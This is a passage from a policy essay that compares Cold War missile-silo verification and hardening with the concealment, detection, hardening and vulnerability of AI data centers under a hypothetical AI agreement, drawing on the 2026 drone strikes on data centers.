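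Teague and colleagues think that underground sites and data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings would appeal more to a cheating government than underwater sites. Technicians could reach the machines easily, and construction would attract less attention. An ordinary building seems the easiest option because neither its deliveries nor its staff would look unusual, though it might be easier to detect than an underwater site once it was running. The team worked out the underwater case in much more detail than the other two, so the ranking is a reasonable judgment rather than a measured result.

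If they are right, a rule about buried sites would address only part of the problem, because searching for tunnels would not reveal accelerators in an ordinary warehouse.

### Why silos were easier to find

American and Soviet analysts looked for launchers that were numerous and built to a few standard designs. An analyst who had studied photographs of one Minuteman or SS-11 field knew what to look for in the next. Silos also had almost no civilian equivalents, so a new one was suspicious wherever it appeared. Data centers, by contrast, are common, and their designs vary by company and climate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, and most of these data centers have nothing to do with a secret AI project.

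Silos also took a long time to build, often about a year, judging by START's rule that an unfinished silo counted after 12 months. Satellites could photograph the open shaft repeatedly during that time. A large new data center may give similar warning. The Federation of American Scientists study found that images taken over months or years can show whether construction matches a company's announcements. But converting an existing building may involve no outside work that a satellite would record.

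A country could also seriously violate an AI agreement by hiding a much smaller share of its capacity than a serious violation of SALT I would have required. If American analysts had missed ten Soviet silos, they would have undercounted the land-based force by less than 1 percent, and each missile would have added little to what the others could do. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold about half of one percent of the chips in Epoch AI's count, but it could complete a prohibited training run on its own.

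Silos were sometimes hard to judge too, as the argument over the control centers showed. But the Americans had already found those structures and were unsure what they were for, whereas analysts looking for data centers might not know which buildings to examine.

### Making the search easier

An agreement could reduce this uncertainty without better satellites. Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA's design information verification, in which inspectors study a facility's plans and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. Inspectors of a buried data center could compare the tunnels with the plans before the owner closed the walls. This would stop a government from declaring a 40-megawatt hall and secretly digging space for another 40 megawatts beside it, but it would not reveal a site the government had never declared.

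The parties would need a right to request visits to suspected sites elsewhere. Satellite images, power records or a tip from a worker might narrow the search to a few buildings, and inspectors could then look inside or place vibration sensors nearby. The draft clauses contain no such right, so a government with good reason to suspect a warehouse could only complain to the joint commission, as the Americans and Soviets did.

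Finding hidden sites would also become easier if the parties tracked new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments would then need only one thorough search, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterward. The chips already there would gradually become obsolete, though better training methods would partly offset this.

Verification would then depend on the first count, and a government that expected an agreement could start moving chips before signing it. The AI Futures Project's estimate allows for a year of such preparation. Governments could make this preparation harder by collecting sales records and dated satellite images before negotiations begin. Analysts who later suspected a building could check when its cooling equipment appeared and which companies were buying chips at the time.

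## Whether hardening works and whether it steadies a rivalry

An attacker who has found a data center must still be able to damage it. Hardening the data center would waste money if a rival could easily defeat the protection, but protection the rival could not defeat might alarm it. The history of missile silos offers evidence on both points, and the 2026 attacks on data centers add a little more.

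### How hardness and accuracy compete

A silo's hardness is the blast pressure above normal air pressure that it can take before it fails, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). A few psi will wreck an ordinary house. A 2,000-psi silo can withstand more than 130 times normal air pressure.

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance, called the lethal radius. Whether it lands that close depends on its median miss distance, which half of all shots beat (the military term is "circular error probable"). If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-curve pattern, the standard estimate of the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

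1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

When the two distances are equal, the chance is 50 percent.

The lethal radius shrinks slowly as a silo gets harder. A blast's energy spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance, so the pressure at twice the distance is only about an eighth as high. The lethal radius therefore varies roughly with the cube root of the ratio of the warhead's explosive yield to the silo's hardness. Making a silo eight times as hard halves the lethal radius and lowers a 50 percent chance of destruction to 16 percent. An attacker could restore the 50 percent chance by halving the median miss distance or by using a warhead with eight times the yield.

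### Whether accuracy overtook the silos

Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) report in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a once-secret RAND study for the Air Force, that the first Minuteman silos, which entered service in 1962, could withstand 100 psi, and later ones 300. The Air Force planned to bring them all to at least 1,000 psi by 1979, in the program whose shelters the Soviets complained about. Builder and colleagues estimated that the upgraded silos could withstand about 2,000 psi, 20 times as much as the first ones.

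Between 1962 and 1975, the median miss distance of Minuteman warheads fell from 5,000 feet to 1,000 feet. By the cube-root rule, a fivefold gain in accuracy cancels a 125-fold gain in hardness. If Soviet missiles became more accurate at a similar rate, the new concrete would not add enough hardness to offset the change.

Soviet missiles were less accurate, but US officials did not know by how much. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) put the SS-11's median miss at about one nautical mile, or 6,000 feet, and gave estimates of 2,400 to 4,300 feet for the SS-9. In 1975, according to Builder and colleagues, estimates for Soviet missiles ranged from 1,500 to 6,000 feet, with projections as low as 600 feet for the models then entering service.

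The table shows what those numbers would have meant. It starts from an example in the RAND report, in which 1,000 warheads of 1.2 megatons, with a median miss of 3,500 feet, leave about 840 Minuteman silos standing. Each silo therefore has a 16 percent chance of being destroyed, which implies a lethal radius of about 1,750 feet. The last column assumes silos eight times as hard.

| Median miss distance | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Chance if the silo were eight times as hard |
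|---|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| 3,500 feet | 16 percent | 4 percent |
| 1,500 feet | 61 percent | 21 percent |
| 1,000 feet | 88 percent | 41 percent |
| 600 feet | More than 99 percent | 77 percent |

In the table, extra hardness saves the most silos when missiles are moderately accurate. Most silos would survive inaccurate missiles anyway, and very accurate ones would destroy most silos even after an eightfold increase in hardness. Builder and colleagues similarly concluded that the hardness of American silos would become relatively unimportant if Soviet missiles missed by 1,000 feet or less.

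The Soviet Union was rebuilding its silos in the same years. The CIA reported in 1972 that new silos of two sizes were appearing at missile bases, that they would probably be harder to disable, and that the Soviets seemed likely to convert older silos to the new designs. American analysts recorded Soviet hardness on a coded scale instead of in psi, but the RAND report gives a single reliable Minuteman III warhead a 55 percent chance of destroying an SS-9 silo and an 18 percent chance of destroying one of the new silos. By the cube-root rule, that difference means the new silos were about eight times as hard.

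To get back to a 55 percent chance, the Americans would have had to cut their median miss from 1,000 feet to about 500. They hoped to reach 600 to 800 feet. With the same warhead, that would have raised the chance to between 27 and 42 percent, recovering only part of what they had lost to the rebuilding.

An attacker could also send more warheads, but the explosion of one can destroy or deflect another arriving nearby, an effect that planners called fratricide. Two warheads aimed at the same silo had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, while those aimed at neighboring silos had to arrive within 10 to 18 seconds of each other. According to Builder and colleagues, analysts generally agreed that a third warhead per silo would not fit within these limits. Two Minuteman III warheads had only a 33 percent chance of success against the new Soviet silos.

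Nobody has tested these calculations in an attack, and the RAND report warns that both sides of the American debate were treating poorly understood effects as settled. By these calculations, hardening gave each country several years of better protection before missiles became accurate enough to offset it. By 1979, as the MX shelter plan showed, the US Air Force no longer trusted its silos to survive an attack.

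### The generators outside the silo

A silo could also survive an attack and then stop working for lack of power. Minuteman silos ran on commercial electricity, with diesel generators as a backup and batteries that lasted 6 hours, or 20 after the upgrade. The generators were outside the silos. At two of the six Minuteman bases they were underground but unhardened. At three others they could withstand 25 psi, and at the newest they could withstand 300 psi.

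Builder and colleagues calculated that the attack that left 840 silos standing would also destroy all but about 165 generators. Some of those would fail to start, so only about 125 silos would still have power after the first day. Maintenance crews would have trouble reaching the rest, and within a month fewer than 60 missiles would be ready to fire. An attack that destroyed only 16 percent of the silos would put more than 90 percent of the missiles out of action.

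This mattered less for missiles than it would for a data center. A government could fire its missiles in the first few hours, while the batteries lasted, but a training run needs power and cooling for weeks or months.

### Two views of what harder silos did for peace

The argument that hardening helped keep the peace is that it gave leaders more time to decide how to respond to a warning. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 1,000 warheads that each have an 88 percent chance of destroying a silo. If the country waits out the attack, it keeps about 120 missiles. If its silos are eight times as hard, it keeps about 590, enough that it can find out whether a warning is real before it responds. A Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and Builder and colleagues thought the Americans could get their own missiles safely away within seven minutes of a presidential order.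 Leaders who expected to lose most of their missiles would have had to decide in the remaining time.

The opposing view is that hard silos can protect a force built to strike first. In the earlier example of three warheads per missile, the attacker kept 666 missiles in reserve. Harder silos would let more of that reserve survive the other side's retaliation, so the attacker might feel safer striking first.

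American intelligence found some support for both views in the Soviet missile force. The CIA thought the Soviets had built so many missiles partly to make sure that many would survive an American attack, and that they had developed the SS-9 for use against hard targets such as the Minuteman silos. The silos alone did not show which purpose mattered more, but the missiles inside them were better evidence. An inaccurate missile such as the early SS-11 could hit only soft targets, so it could not disarm the United States however well its silo protected it.

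Neither country attacked, but hardening may not be the reason. Builder and colleagues list other reasons a first strike would have been unattractive, including the submarines and bombers that would have survived it and the chance that the other side would launch its missiles on warning. They also found no serious historical research supporting the theory that vulnerable missiles drive arms races, and thought politics, institutions and money explained more. The argument that harder silos reduced the pressure to fire early is logically sound, but there is no way to tell from the historical record how much difference they made.

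### The attacks on data centers in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, gives this account and calls it the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was also a deliberate target.

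The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has not said when service will return.

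Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers too. In July a Russian strike damaged a large one in Kyiv. In October Ukrainian drones disabled three that belonged to Yandex, Russia's main internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* places one of them in Vladimir. The three sites held Yandex's supercomputers, which use American A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Days later Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

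The attacks show that a few drones can disable an ordinary data center for more than six months, but they did not test how well hardening works, because none of these buildings was a bunker.

### How owners and governments have responded

The UAE is rethinking its plan for a single 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials now expect to spread most of it across the country and may put some sites underground or inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. The changes may also include blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

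Dispersal would make the computing harder to destroy but would also give a rival more sites to watch. SALT I ruled out dispersal for silos, but the draft clauses would allow it for data centers if the owner declared each new hall.

In Russia, Vladimir Putin signed a decree in August that lets the government temporarily take over critical facilities whose owners fail to protect them. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some operators have begun to shield equipment outside their buildings. At other sites, Russians have tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens, though the oil company Rosneft admits in a leaked document that many of these defenses cannot guarantee a site's safety. Owners must pay for much of this themselves. The Finance Ministry has refused to let large companies deduct the cost of drone defense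 from their taxes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Cawley (2026) reported in November, in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, that Russia also wants to camouflage its data centers and might move them underground. The draft clauses would let an owner thicken the walls of a declared site but not camouflage its power and cooling equipment. A government at war might care more about camouflage than about thicker walls, since paint and netting are much cheaper than concrete.

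### What a bunker costs

The most specific public figure for an underground data center in the United States is more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the cost of building above ground. It comes from Larry Hall, quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), who owns the bunker company Survival Condo and so has a reason to make bunkers sound affordable. At $2,000 per square foot, an average data center of about 100,000 square feet would cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. The cheapest project his company has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

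These sums are small compared with the cost of the computers. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus will cost $30 billion for one gigawatt, or about $3 billion per 100 megawatts. If 100 megawatts of machines fit into 215,000 square feet, the same density as in the earlier 10-megawatt example, putting them underground would add about $215 million at Hall's prices, or 7 percent. A government that considered the site vital could pay even three times that much.

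Time may be the greater obstacle. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. At the rate of improvement used earlier, chips become about four times as efficient in three years, so an owner who waited for a bunker could fall behind a rival who built above ground. Hall's figures support the claim in the sabotage-deterrence literature that burying a data center is slow, but they give weaker support to the claim that it is expensive.

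Few owners have spent much on protection of any kind. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, says physical security makes up 5 percent or less of the construction budget at many data centers, and sometimes less than 1 percent. The association's members sell security equipment and would benefit if owners spent more. But Jones also found that few companies were building underground and that protection against missiles had not been a priority. Owners had worried more about car bombs and intruders, and had bought blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers and stronger doors.

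### What stays exposed

A bunker protects the servers but not the chillers, diesel generators and gas turbines that usually stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said destroying some of the chillers could take a whole site offline.

Substations and overhead lines are hard to shield, so a hardened site would need its own generators and fuel. A diesel generator produces roughly four kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter of fuel. A 100-megawatt site would burn about 1.8 million liters in three days, or about 60 tanker loads. An owner could store that much underground, but the machines would stop when it ran out unless the site could be resupplied or had a reactor or a protected gas supply.

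**Cooling.** Owners can install spare chillers and spread them out so that one drone cannot disable them all. But even a buried site needs air openings or water pipes to release heat, and an attacker who can block or destroy these can disable the site without breaking through the roof.

A data center that serves customers is useless to them if an attacker cuts its fiber-optic cables. According to Kahn, 17 submarine cables run through the Red Sea alone, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. A site training a model depends less on outside cables, because the heavy traffic is between chips in the same building. Cutting the fiber would therefore harm ordinary business more than the kind of project a rival might fear most.

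The machines are also delicate. The closest Cold War counterpart to a hardened data center was probably Safeguard, the American missile defense system, which kept its radars and computers in hardened buildings. *Nuclear Vulnerability and Hardening*, a chapter on the work of Bell Laboratories, describes how the builders protected this equipment. A nuclear explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that can send thousands of amperes through exposed wires, so they lined the equipment rooms with welded steel and put filters where wires entered. Tests showed that digital equipment was at least three times as easy to disrupt as analog equipment. One radar contained 991 units that had to withstand the shaking from an explosion. A data center with 100,000 accelerators would have far more equipment to protect, though its owner might decide to prepare only for conventional weapons.

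Backing up data is a cheaper kind of protection. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, recommends storing data in several regions, and backups protected most of the AWS customers. An AI developer could protect a finished model in the same way. But a copy would not replace destroyed chips, so an attack could still delay the next model.

### Protection against drones

How hardening affects a rivalry depends partly on which weapons it stops. Nets, barriers and thicker walls around the chillers would help against small drones. They would do little to stop the United States or China from destroying the other's data centers, since both have much more powerful weapons. Neither government would therefore have much reason to object if the other added these defenses.

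Hardening might prevent retaliation against the wrong country. If an unidentified drone wrecked a Chinese data center during a crisis, Beijing might blame Washington and retaliate. A data center that could survive the attack would give both governments time to find out who was responsible.

The wars of 2026 also count against the hope that exposed data centers will restrain their owners. Russia and Ukraine both had vulnerable sites, but Russia attacked Ukraine's and Ukraine then attacked Russia's. RUSI's analysts think Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, disrupt daily life and perhaps interfere with military computing. None of these motives involves stopping a dangerous AI project. Because the countries were already at war, their attacks do not test whether the threat of sabotage could deter a country from building superintelligence in peacetime. But they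 show that data centers left exposed to preserve that threat would also be exposed to other attackers.

### Protection against sabotage

Guards, vetted staff and locked equipment rooms make covert attacks on data centers harder. This could calm a rivalry, because a government would have less reason to suspect its rival when a faulty part causes an unexplained failure. But it could also leave a determined rival with missiles as its only means of attack, the danger that *Against racing to AGI* warns of.

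How a rival responds to hardening probably depends on how frightened it is. A government that only wants to slow a competitor might give up if sabotage became too difficult, but one that expected the project to end in catastrophe might turn to bombing. No event so far shows which response is more likely.

### Protection against missiles

Missile-proof roofs and deep bunkers raise the hardest questions. Silos were built to survive near misses, but a modern guided missile can land within meters of its aim point, so a data center would have to withstand a nearly direct hit. If the history of silos is a guide, better weapons will eventually overcome any given thickness of concrete. Until then, an attacker would need larger missiles, special penetrating bombs or nuclear weapons.

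Hardening data centers would make an attack on them less tempting, but more destructive if it came. Americans had the same argument about their missile silos in the 1970s. According to Builder and colleagues, some saw an advantage in forcing an attacker to use so many warheads on American soil, because no Soviet leader could expect the United States not to respond. Others thought the silos were drawing those warheads toward the people they were meant to protect.

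The main argument for hardening missile silos applies less well to data centers. An owner who fears losing a missile can fire it, so protecting the missile removes a reason to start a nuclear war. A data center cannot be fired, but its owner might respond to a threat by rushing a training run, skipping safety tests or attacking the rival's missiles and drones first. Hardening would reduce the pressure to do these things, but that pressure is weaker and less direct than the pressure on a leader with 30 minutes to save a missile force.

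Hardening could still discourage an attack. If a single missile could set back a rival's AI program by six months or more, a government that was losing the race might be tempted to fire one. A strong roof would make that gamble less attractive.

A rival might attack a data center before its hardening is finished. If a bunker takes three years to build, a rival that expects to lose its last chance to stop the project has three years to act. The United States and the Soviet Union both spent much of the 1970s hardening their silos, and neither attacked the other's before the work was done. Each knew that its opponent's submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. An attack on American or Chinese data centers would likewise leave the victim's nuclear forces intact, so both governments would have strong reasons for restraint, whether or not hardening was under way. Those reasons might not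 be enough for a government that believed its rival was about to build a superintelligence, a fear that had no equivalent in the case of silos.

SALT I limited interceptors but not hardening, partly because interceptors can protect more than the site where they are based. The Straits Times reports that planners are adding air defenses to the design of the Abu Dhabi data center campus. Interceptors bought to protect the computers there might also protect nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The draft clauses do not mention interceptors, so an agreement based on those clauses would not limit the number or range of interceptors.
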